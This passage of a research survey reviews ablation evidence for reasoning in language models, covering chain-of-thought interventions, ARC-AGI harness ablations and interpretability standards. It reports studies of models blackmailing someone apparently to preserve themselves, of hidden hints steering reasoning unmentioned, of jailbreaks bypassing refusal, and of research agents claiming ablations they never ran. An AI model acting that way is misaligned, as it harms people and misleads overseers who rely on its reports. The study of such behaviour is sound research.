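To test the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the units ranked as most important and measured how much less probable the later text became. On school-level word problems, removing the units AttriCoT chose lowered the probability more than removing those chosen by a related method from *Thought Anchors*, which hides a sentence from the model's attention. The totals for one 8-billion-parameter model were 231 and 196. On logic puzzles the two methods were close. The test favors AttriCoT, which also finds important units by deleting them. The test also measures only whether the model would still have written the same sentences, so a model that could reach the same answer by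 another route would look as dependent on the deleted sentence as one that could not.

### Models that check their work

When altering a step in a chain of thought has little effect on the final answer, it can mean that the model ignored the step or that it checked it. For example, a researcher might reverse one fact in a chain of thought about a queue, and the model might write "wait", reread the question, correct the fact and give the right answer. The answer has not changed, but the model had to read the altered step to find the mistake.

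Such recoveries are common. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open models at five points on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve. The seven alterations included a false mathematical fact, a wrong next step, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models then continued each altered text eight times. In most conditions, most of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem.

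The models reacted to the alteration in ways that researchers miss if they measure only the final answer. Expressions of doubt, which normally occur in about 15 per cent of sentences, became more frequent, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovery also lengthened the reasoning, by more than 50 per cent in every model after the Wikipedia paragraph.

Paraphrasing the reasoning reduced accuracy most consistently, even though the content stayed the same. The paraphrases expressed less doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Wording can therefore affect the answer independently of the facts and calculations it expresses.

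A model may also write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, much as a backup component takes over inside the network. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the whole text. They studied a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. With the original importance score, all types of sentence looked about equally important. Once they excluded runs in which the idea returned, sentences planning the blackmail stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect.

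The same study found that sentences written by hand to discourage blackmail changed the outcome much less than sentences with similar meanings that the model produced at that point. Models often ignored or overrode text that didn't fit. Zhao and colleagues' altered numbers may also fit poorly, in which case some of the steps they classed as decorative matter more than the scores suggest.

### When the test changes the mechanism

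*Schrödinger's CoT*, a manuscript from Brown University (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), tested the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B on sums of two three-digit numbers, using 256 chains of thought in a fixed format. To add 111 and 435, for example, the text first adds 400, then 30, then 5. The researchers changed a digit in one step and checked whether the model's next output changed to match, which it did only 39.3 per cent of the time on average.

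When the model could continue freely, it explicitly corrected the mistake in 73.3 per cent of 60 hand-labelled cases. In others, it reached the right answer without mentioning an error. For instance, after the researchers changed a number in 252 + 175, it wrote 252 + 500 − 325, which has the same total.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model normally relies on these steps but attends less to a number that looks wrong. To test this on one step, they recorded attention patterns on unaltered problems and imposed them while the model read an altered one. The model then followed the altered number 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when its attention was free to change. When they instead imposed patterns recorded on other altered problems, the figure was 14.7 per cent, so freezing attention did not by itself make the model follow the altered number.

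The ordinary test thus understated how much the model relies on this step when it is intact. The 73.3 per cent figure is also an imperfect measure, since forcing attention is another intervention. The effect was weaker for most other steps, and the model can probably do these sums without writing anything down. Even so, a low score after altering a step is poor evidence that the original step was unused, unless the researcher has also checked whether the alteration changed how the model processes the text.

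### Whether the text describes the computation

Kang and colleagues distinguish a cause from a justification. Someone who remembers that 4 + 7 is 11 may write out the working only because a teacher asks for it, in which case the working justifies the answer but did not cause it.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used activation patching to measure how much of an answer passes through the written reasoning. They ran a model with and without a chain of thought. At one layer, they replaced the activations at the positions of the reasoning tokens with activations from the run without reasoning, and measured the drop in the log probability of the answer, Δ_text. Replacing activations at the same number of other positions gave a control drop, Δ_control. The *CoT Mediation Index* for that layer is

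CMI = max(0, Δ_text − Δ_control) / (Δ_text + Δ_control)

with a floor that sets the index to 0 when both drops are tiny. Drops of 3 and 1 would give an index of 0.5.

On questions that require combining everyday facts, the average index across layers was 0.082 in Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 in the much larger phi-4 and 0 in Qwen3-4B. These low averages are not good evidence that the models bypass their reasoning. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge, an early layer may read the reasoning text and copy the relevant information to other positions, so that patching the text at later layers has no effect. The average over all layers will then be low even if the answer depends entirely on the text. The index is more useful for finding the layers where a model still uses its reasoning.

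Written reasoning can also affect the answer through its meaning and still leave out the real cause. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favours answer B. They collected 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and transplanted the opening sentences into prompts that contained no hint. The more sentences they transplanted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small decisions in the reasoning, such as whether to reconsider a step, and the text passed this influence on without showing readers where it came from.

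### Small open models and frontier models

Among these experiments, only the tests of filler include closed frontier models, and those models date from 2025.

| Finding | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Filler can raise accuracy | 34 million parameters, later Claude Opus 4.5 and other frontier models, with mixed results |
| Training on irrelevant records can work | About 380 million, with a similar result in an 8-billion-parameter model |
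| Many steps have minimal effect | Open models from 1.5 billion to about a trillion |
| Plans matter more than calculations | Mainly 14 billion |
| Restated ideas hide a step's effect | Four open models, including DeepSeek-R1 |
| Models recover from altered reasoning | Open models from 1.5 to 32 billion |
| Altering a step changes attention | Mainly 20 billion |

Model size probably affects these results, but not all in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps, though not consistently. von Recum and colleagues found that larger models recovered more reliably. If that trend continues, altering a step in a frontier model's reasoning will change the answer even less often, and the result will be harder to interpret.

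Outside researchers cannot easily test whether the written reasoning of leading companies' models affects their answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026, the company released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Deleting a sentence from that summary would not show whether the original reasoning mattered, because the model did not use the summary to find the proof.

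## Ablating the system around the model

A benchmark score measures the whole language-model system. Besides a model and its written reasoning, the system may include a search over candidate answers, a vote, a checker, tools, or further training on the test's own examples. Researchers can remove these parts one at a time, much as they remove attention heads, and this is often easier because programmers have already divided the software around the model into separate parts.

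Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that every task follows a different rule so that nobody can prepare for it. ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but has harder rules, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The organisers publish some tasks and keep others hidden for official scoring.

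### Switching a part off or training without it

A researcher can switch off a part of a finished system to test whether the system uses that part when it answers. They can also retrain the system without the part to test whether developers need it to build an equally good system.

Removing a part from a finished system can give a different result from retraining the system without it, and the difference can go in either direction. The finished system may not need a part that helped it learn, just as a child who can already balance on a bicycle doesn't need the stabilisers she learned with. Conversely, a finished system may fail completely without a part only because the rest of the system developed around it, and a retrained system might manage without that part.

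### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from August 2025, used both methods on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving network with 27 million parameters. The analysis is a good example of how to find out which part of a system produces its score, although HRM is not a language model. Sapient, the Singapore company that developed HRM, had reported 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only about 1,000 tasks, and credited the result to the model's brain-inspired hierarchy.

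ARC Prize first ran the system on hidden tasks, where it solved 32 per cent of those from ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent of those from ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 score was below the claimed 41 per cent, a drop at the high end of normal. But a network that had merely overfitted to the public tasks might have scored 10 per cent or less, so the ARC-AGI-1 result was real.

HRM works as follows:

1. Software makes up to 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating or flipping the grids or swapping colours.
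2. The network receives one input grid and a label that identifies the task and the alteration. It does not receive the task's example pairs.
3. Two modules, a slow "planner" and a fast "worker", repeatedly update a shared internal state, and the network produces an output grid.
4. An *outer loop* feeds the result back in for another round of refinement, until a learned signal stops it or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.
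5. The system reverses the alterations and takes a majority vote over the answers for the different copies.

The network never receives the examples as input, so it has to learn each rule during training. Its training data therefore includes the example pairs from the test tasks, but not the answers to the test inputs.

The table lists the main ablations, which used the public tasks. In each, the researchers changed one part and retrained the network.

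| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Either module takes more or fewer steps | Lower |
| Two rounds of the outer loop instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight rounds instead of one | Doubles |
| Always 16 rounds, with no learned stopping signal | A few points lower |
| Training on the 400 test tasks only, without 560 others | 31 per cent instead of 41 |
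| 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost unchanged |

The hierarchy, which Sapient had credited for HRM's performance, hardly mattered. With a single round, the ordinary transformer did as well as HRM, even though ARC Prize had not tuned the transformer's settings. Vakde's later *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* supports this. It reports that score on the public tasks with a small ordinary transformer, although his training method also differed in other ways.

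The outer loop mattered much more, but mainly during training. When ARC Prize took a network trained with up to 16 rounds and allowed it only one round at test time, it still scored over 15 points more than a network trained and tested with one round. More rounds at test time helped less. Someone who only switched the loop off in the finished network would therefore have badly underestimated its importance.

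The experiment on training data provides the most evidence about reasoning. HRM kept about three-quarters of its score without the 560 other tasks, so most of its success did not depend on general skills learned from them. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mainly does *test-time training*, in which a system adjusts its weights to fit the examples of the task it has to solve. The weights then store something like a program for that task. Some transfer between the 400 test tasks was still possible. To rule it out, the researchers would have had to train a separate network on each task, as Liao and Gu had done with an earlier system that scored 21 per cent. The ARC Prize researchers guessed that HRM would do about as well under that restriction but did not have time to check.

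Much of the search for a rule therefore happens during training. The trained network can't handle a new task because it has no label for it.

### Voting and labels in the Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a simpler, 7-million-parameter successor to HRM. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) removed parts of a trained TRM and tested it, without retraining, on the 400 public tasks.

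TRM solved 40.00 per cent of the puzzles with a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each, and 29.25 per cent with a single run on the original. Voting added 10.75 points, more than a quarter of the higher score.

Replacing every puzzle's label with the same blank label reduced the score to zero, and so did giving each puzzle a random wrong label. This shows that this network needs the correct label, but not that the label is where any reasoning happens. In this design the label identifies which rule to apply, so removing it is like removing the question. The result also doesn't show that every network of this kind needs labels. Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that earlier versions of HRM received example pairs instead and worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles.

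TRM also refines its answer over several steps. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that it solved 38.25 per cent after the first step and 40.50 per cent after the fourth. As with HRM, refinement at test time added little, although training with it may still have been important. But they measured these steps only with voting, which can correct some errors, so refinement might matter more without voting.

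### A harness around a language model

Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, kept one language model fixed and changed the software around it. The model was DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning mode off. Their main harness, the pipeline, has five stages:

1. Five "explorers", each a separate session with the model, study the example pairs and describe the patterns they find.
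2. Five "definers", also sessions with the model, read all the descriptions, and each writes a Python program that carries out the rule.
3. The harness runs each program on the example inputs and counts the correct outputs.
4. If a program gets at least half of the examples right but not all, its definer sees the failures and may revise it once.
5. The harness ranks the programs by their scores, merges those that give the same answer to the test input, and submits the top two answers.

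A second harness, the orchestrator, also lets a definer request new explorers when its program fails. The results are for the 400 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

| System | Attempts | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 1 | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| Model writes its reasoning first | 1 | 30.0% | $0.004 |
| Pipeline | 2 | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| Orchestrator | 2 | 67.25% | $0.62 |

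The second attempt explains little of the pipeline's advantage, since it solved 54.75 per cent with one attempt.

Moghe and Chin removed two parts of the pipeline. Without the scratchpad, a tool that lets definers write private notes, the score fell by 5.75 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.50 to 9.00). Without the revision in stage 4, the score fell by 0.75 points, and the interval included zero. The researchers did not need a new run for the second test, because definers do not know in advance that they may get to revise, so their first programs could be scored as they were.

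The larger gain, from 30.0 to 57.5 per cent, is harder to attribute to a single change. Moghe and Chin credit it largely to splitting the work between explorers and definers, but the pipeline also adds Python programs, a check against the examples and many more calls to the model. Reducing the explorers from five to one lowered the best score to 45.5 per cent, so exploration clearly helps. Removing the explorers entirely while keeping the definers and the check would show how much the split contributes.

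The weak effect of revision is specific to this pipeline. Researchers call both this step and HRM's outer loop "refinement", but revising a half-right program once differs greatly from running that loop. Other harnesses gain much more from refinement. Chollet and colleagues verified that a harness built by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent by repeatedly refining its answers.

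Moghe and Chin repeated the comparison with a second model, Qwen3-235B, on 99 tasks. Each step up in the harness again improved results, and they conclude that the harness rather than the specific model drives the gains. Their figures suggest that both matter, since Qwen3 went from solving 17 per cent of tasks when answering directly to 55 per cent with the orchestrator, while DeepSeek went from 15 to 70 per cent.

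### When parts depend on each other

Two parts *interact* if the value of one depends on whether the other is present. To measure this, a researcher needs the system's score with both parts, with each part alone and with neither. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports all four scores for a system built around the model Grok-4.

The system first identifies objects in the grids and looks for 22 kinds of transformation, such as filling an enclosed hole. It then gives Grok-4 the patterns that recur across the examples, as hints. The second part is *self-consistency*, which samples several answers and takes a majority vote on each cell. On the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the scores were:

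| | With self-consistency | Without |
|---|---|---|
| With hints | 24.4% | 20.5% |
| Without hints | 17.5% | 15.0% |

Removing the hints lowers the score by 6.9 points, and removing self-consistency lowers it by 3.9. These drops add up to 10.8 points, but the two parts together raise the score by only 9.4. The 1.4-point difference is the interaction between them. It amounts to fewer than two of the 120 tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

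An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a system scores 20 with neither part, 30 with either part alone and 60 with both. Removing either part costs 30 points, which seems to give the two parts credit for 60, yet together they add only 40. If s is the score, the interaction between parts A and B is

I = s(A and B) − s(A) − s(B) + s(neither) = 60 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 20

Each single removal counts these 20 points, so adding the two results counts them twice. A search and a checker could behave this way, since a search is of little use if nothing can pick out the right candidate, and a checker needs more than one candidate to be of much use.

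Redundant parts, like the backup heads in GPT-2, produce the opposite error, because removing only one has little effect. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages what a part adds over every order of adding the parts. In the invented example, A adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is 20, and so is B's. The shares add up to the right total, but they don't show that each part adds only 10 points alone.

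Removing a part can also take away more than its name suggests. In the system that Das and colleagues built, the "symbolic" hints come partly from two other language models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, so removing the hints also removes those models' contributions.

### Equal-compute controls

Most additions to a harness also make the system do more computation. An *equal-compute control* removes the addition and lets the system use the same amount of computation in a simpler way. If the system then does just as well, the gain came from the extra computation, not the addition's design.

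The pipeline that Moghe and Chin tested costs about 60 times as much per task as one answer with written reasoning. A fair control would therefore allow about 60 such answers. How the control chooses among them matters too. Suppose the model has a 5 per cent chance of writing a correct program on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct program in 60 is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

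A reliable check against the examples could find that program, whereas a vote might well choose a more common wrong answer. A control that tests the explorers' value should keep the check and use their budget to generate more programs. There is some evidence that more programs would not be enough, since adding definers beyond the third helped the pipeline only a little.

Removing a part can also make a system cheaper to run, and a fair comparison should give the ablated system the same budget as the original. The pipeline without its scratchpad cost 32 per cent less, so some of the 5.75-point difference may come from having less text rather than from losing private notes in particular. Moghe and Chin acknowledge that their test cannot separate the two explanations. Das and colleagues similarly warn that their ablations are not a complete compute-matched proof, because the hints require extra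 processing.

Researchers also need to specify which quantity they hold equal when they compare systems. ARC Prize matched HRM and the transformer by number of parameters, but HRM used more computation, which may explain part of its small lead. The same concern applies to the outer loop, because training with more rounds uses more computation per example.

### ARC-AGI scores in late 2026

AI systems now solve most of the tasks in all three versions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) put the best score on ARC-AGI-1 above 96 per cent as early as February 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition, whose results came out in December, scored 91.25 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner.

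Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness. The standard harness passes on only the notes that a model chooses to keep. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. Faisal gives these scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

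The choice of harness is in effect an ablation of memory. OpenAI describes the same kind of change for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

More spending does not explain the difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model, at its highest reasoning effort, scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent for about $17,000 with the adapter. Raising reasoning effort from medium to the maximum added 24.1 points with the standard harness but only 0.2 with the adapter, where the score was already close to 100.

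The adapter preserves reasoning the model has already done, but it does not work out the rules of the games itself. If a model's developers trained it with its earlier reasoning available, the standard harness may also put it in an unfamiliar situation, much as zero ablation can give later layers a value they never normally receive.

Competition systems combine many more parts. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one with public leaderboard scores of 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. It uses a compressed open model, several agents that write and test programs, and files where the agents record rules they have confirmed. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary choices rather than any single component. If the parts are complementary, removing them one at a time would credit several of them with the same points.

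### The model inside the system

These experiments all treat the model as a single part. They can show that a vote adds 10.75 points, but not how the network reached the other 29.25. The division is even less clear for language models, because the explorers and definers in the pipeline are the same model under different prompts. The harness controls when the model is called and which answers are kept, but the model still has to find the rule.

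These ablations also do not show whether the model finds rules by an abstract mechanism or recognises familiar ones. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a task. These are the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had evidently learned from ARC data, though they could not tell how much this helped. Using the same model in every condition does not remove the problem, since a harness may work well because it gives the model more chances to find a familiar rule. Researchers could check for this by repeating each ablation on newly written tasks.

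With an open model, researchers could also combine the two kinds of ablation. They might find attention heads that matter when the model answers directly, then remove those heads while the full harness is running. If the direct answers get worse but the harness still solves the tasks, its repeated attempts and checker are compensating for the missing heads. If both fail, the harness depends on the same mechanism as the direct answers, and the next step would be to test that mechanism on new content.

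## What research roadmaps require

Eight proposals from 2024 to 2026 set out what evidence researchers should give for claims about AI systems. They include agendas for *mechanistic interpretability* (the study of how neural networks work internally), standards for causal claims, and ways to measure general ability. None makes ablation or causal localisation a condition for crediting a system with general reasoning. The proposals that discuss ablation treat it as evidence about mechanisms, and those about general ability rely on performance.

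### Decomposition, description and validation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by the question of how a model solved a general class of problems, which is close to the question about general reasoning. The paper describes the idea that generalisation comes from shared computation as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. If the hypothesis is right, a model that can order both people and parcels should use some of the same components for both.

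They divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps:

1. Decomposition: break the network into simpler parts.
2. Description: form a hypothesis about what each part does, including what activates it and what it affects.
3. Validation: test whether the hypothesis predicts the network's behaviour. If it does not, return to an earlier step.

Ablation can help with the second and third steps. A researcher may ablate a component to find out what it affects, then test the resulting hypothesis by predicting what further ablations will do. But problems with the first step carry over to the others. Attention heads, like single neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may span several layers, so a head may not be a natural unit to remove.

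Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Predicting the effect of an ablation is one of several ways they list to validate a hypothesis. Others include explaining a model's unusual failures and replacing part of a network with a handmade version, as one group did with the curve detectors in an image network.

The highest standard on the list is competitive usefulness, which means that a method achieves a practical goal in a fair comparison with the alternatives, on tasks that aren't cherry-picked. For reasoning, a researcher might use a proposed ordering mechanism to predict which unfamiliar problems a model will get wrong. The mechanism would meet the standard if these predictions were better than those of someone who knew only the model's past scores, but not if the only evidence were a large drop in performance after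 an ablation.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues discuss when researchers need mechanistic evidence and list four main uses for it: finding intentions that are not visible in a model's outputs, understanding the mechanism behind a behaviour, verifying that a capability is absent, and giving safety guarantees for inputs outside the tested range. They note that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present.

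By this standard, an ablation isn't needed to show that a system can solve ordering problems. General reasoning is harder to classify, because crediting a system with it means claiming both that it has a capability and that it will cope with content outside the test.

For claims about mechanisms, Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions of evaluation, and hold that none is enough alone:

- *Attribution faithfulness*: do the importance scores that a method gives to components match the effects of intervening on them?
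- *Completeness*: how much of the behaviour do the components account for?
- *Stability*: do the findings survive changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase?
- *Causal validity*: are the components necessary, sufficient and specific?
- *Human interpretability*: does the explanation help people predict or correct the model's behaviour?

Ablation belongs mainly to causal validity. If M is the model's average performance on a behaviour and M₋ₛ is its performance with the components S ablated, then

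necessity = 1 − M₋ₛ / M

Sufficiency is the performance with everything except S ablated, divided by M. Unlike the faithfulness score in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, these ratios do not subtract what a fully ablated model would score. If an ablation reduces accuracy on four-option questions from 80 per cent to 25, which is chance, the necessity score is 1 − 25/80, or about 0.69, even though none of the measured ability is left. Barez and colleagues also ask for a matched random control, which makes such scores easier to interpret.

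Their specificity score divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. In the earlier invented grid, removing the addition circuit lowered performance by 50 points on addition, 3 on grammar and 35 on ordering, so its specificity is 50/88, or 0.57. The ordering circuit scores 48/138, or 0.35. A component that affects ten tasks equally scores 0.1. A general reasoning mechanism would therefore score poorly unless the control tasks required no reasoning.

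None of the five dimensions is devoted to new content, although the paraphrase test under stability comes closest. Reasoning also poses a practical problem, because most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token. Barez and colleagues consider it an open challenge to summarise the computations behind behaviour that spans many tokens, such as a long chain of thought.

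### Judging methods by their usefulness

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for *pragmatic interpretability*. In this approach, researchers choose a measurable proxy task on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal. They then judge a method by its results on that task, not by internal measures such as how accurately it reconstructs activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe and respond to this proposal in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026).

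Under this standard, an ablation is worth doing if it helps with the task. Barez and colleagues contrast the approach with *ambitious interpretability*, whose supporters want a complete causal understanding of a model's computation, even if that takes a lot of resources.

Joshi and colleagues reply that pragmatists still need to know why a method works. Success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but not on the real goal. They mention that probes built on sparse autoencoder features have failed when the data changed. The queue problem has the same weakness. If the proxy includes only questions about the two ends of a queue, a method that has found the shortcut will look as useful as one that has found an ordering procedure.

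### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to match each claim to one of three levels of causal question, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: observation, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests, which a prompt called a *jailbreak* can get around.

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
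|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations induce refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have caused refusal? | On this run, the change would have caused refusal | The same change works on other prompts |

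Most of the ablation results in earlier sections are averages over many prompts, which puts them on the second level. Joshi and colleagues classify necessity for a particular prompt as a third-level claim. An average can hide differences between prompts. If a model solves 100 ordering problems, but only 70 of them after an ablation, the component was necessary for 30 problems and unnecessary for the other 70, at least with that replacement value.

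They regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases, where a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the component ablated and, without random sampling, get a definite result. The harder problem, which they also raise, is deciding what else to hold fixed. GPT-2's name movers, for example, have a direct effect and a total effect, and either can be given as the answer to what would have happened without them.

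The conference abstract of the same paper describes counterfactuals differently, as predictions of behaviour on unseen examples, which is closer to what generality requires. The abstract also lists three practical requirements for findings that generalise: the findings should be robust to changes in the data, researchers should examine how sensitive the findings are to assumptions, and interventions should combine predictably.

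Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to measure how often claims go beyond their evidence. They assigned one level to the method behind each claim and another to its wording, treating verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This figure depends on how literally one takes these verbs, and they accept that some may only be conventions of the field.

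Even evidence at the right level may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, an abstract ordering mechanism and one tied to particular content could respond identically to every ablation on queue problems, and differ only when researchers change the content of the problems.

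### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

An ablation or a patch supports a conclusion about a mechanism only under certain conditions, which Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call *identification assumptions*. They list three for activation patching:

- *Circuit completeness*: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
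- *Pathway exclusivity*: patching does not activate a dormant parallel pathway.
- *Metric sufficiency*: the measure captures the behaviour in question.

GPT-2's backup heads show how the first can fail, and the dormant units in Makelov and colleagues' copying network show how the second can fail. Lin and Liu also list assumptions for probing with ablation. One is that the ablation removes all the information about the concept, but Jiang's refitted probes cast doubt on this.

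The main complaint in these roadmaps is that researchers treat a good score, such as high faithfulness, as proof that the required conditions are met. A score measures what changed after the intervention, but it does not rule out other mechanisms that could have produced the same change.

Lin and Liu support the complaint with two audits. In the first, one person examined ten papers, including a search of the main text. Six discussed some identification assumptions, but none had a section devoted to them. In the second, two people coded 30 papers, and again none had such a section. Between 19 and 26 of the 30, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved, used a validation score in place of an identification argument.

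The larger audit is weaker than it looks, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract would rarely contain a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 abstracts is little evidence about the papers. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their samples cannot establish how common the problem is, but argue that the duty to state assumptions applies regardless.

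They ask authors of papers that use causal language to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of the evidence that would count against it.
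5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

They apply this to the GPT-2 name-completion circuit and argue that its discoverers never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. This criticism is partly unfair, because Wang and colleagues searched for backup heads, proposed a test of completeness, and reported sets of components on which their own circuit failed it. However, they did not present completeness as an assumption their causal claim depended on.

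The proposal borrows from econometrics, where researchers routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate so that others can dispute them. It applies only to papers that make causal claims. Researchers would need to list their assumptions if they claimed that a system solves unfamiliar problems by means of an ordering circuit, but not if they reported only that it solves 90 per cent of them.

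### Certifying a measured effect

Even with its assumptions stated, an experiment may have used too few prompts, or the researcher may have stopped when the result looked good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a statistical remedy. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, D, and a distribution of interventions, Π. The claim is then about the average score

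θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input drawn from D, I is an intervention drawn from Π, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, Y is the share of the lost logit difference that the patch restores, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1.

If the number of runs n is fixed in advance, a standard bound guarantees that the measured average is within ε of θ with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

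n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence requires 738 runs. This guarantee does not hold if the researcher keeps checking the results and uses them to decide when to stop. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, ranges that contain θ at every sample size simultaneously with at least the stated probability, so they remain valid whenever the researcher stops.

On GPT-2's name-completion task, restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered an average of 0.972 of the clean behaviour. A confidence sequence that adapts to the variation in the data certified a recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 samples, compared with 1,875 for a simpler one. A circuit of three heads recovered 0.964 and needed 110 samples. Values above 1 count as 1, so the score would not show whether a circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

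The choice of interventions can matter much more than the number of samples. Asiaee also tested simplified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The test swapped internal values between images and checked whether each simplified network still gave the same answer as the original. One version, which kept half the units in a layer, agreed with the original 99.0 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 68.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

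A certificate therefore covers only the inputs and interventions that the researcher declared. If D contains only queue problems, more samples make the estimate for queues more precise but provide no evidence about parcels. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not identification, so it complements Lin and Liu's list of assumptions but cannot replace it.

All these standards also assume that someone ran the experiment. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about AI agents that carry out interpretability research, Tan reports that some agents claimed to have run ablations that did not appear in their code. Tan's group is building another agent to check whether such work follows its plan, whether others can reproduce it, and whether its findings generalise. The last check is the hardest to define, because even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a study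 to generalise.

### Measuring general ability

Roadmaps for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) start from performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework covering ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

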